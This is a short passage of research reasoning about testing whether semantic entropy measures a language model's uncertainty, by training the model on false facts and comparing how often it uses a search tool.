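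If semantic entropy stayed high after training on the false facts, the researcher would first have to check that the training had worked, for example by testing whether the model relies on those facts when it reasons about something else. If it does, the high entropy would be strong evidence that semantic entropy doesn't measure uncertainty. A fall in entropy would support the view that it does, but would fit equally well with the view that it measures only agreement among answers, since training a model on one answer makes it repeat that answer. The model's use of a search tool could help distinguish these views. If the model is unsure when its answers vary, it should search more often on those questions than on equally difficult ones where its answers agree, and it should search less often after the training.
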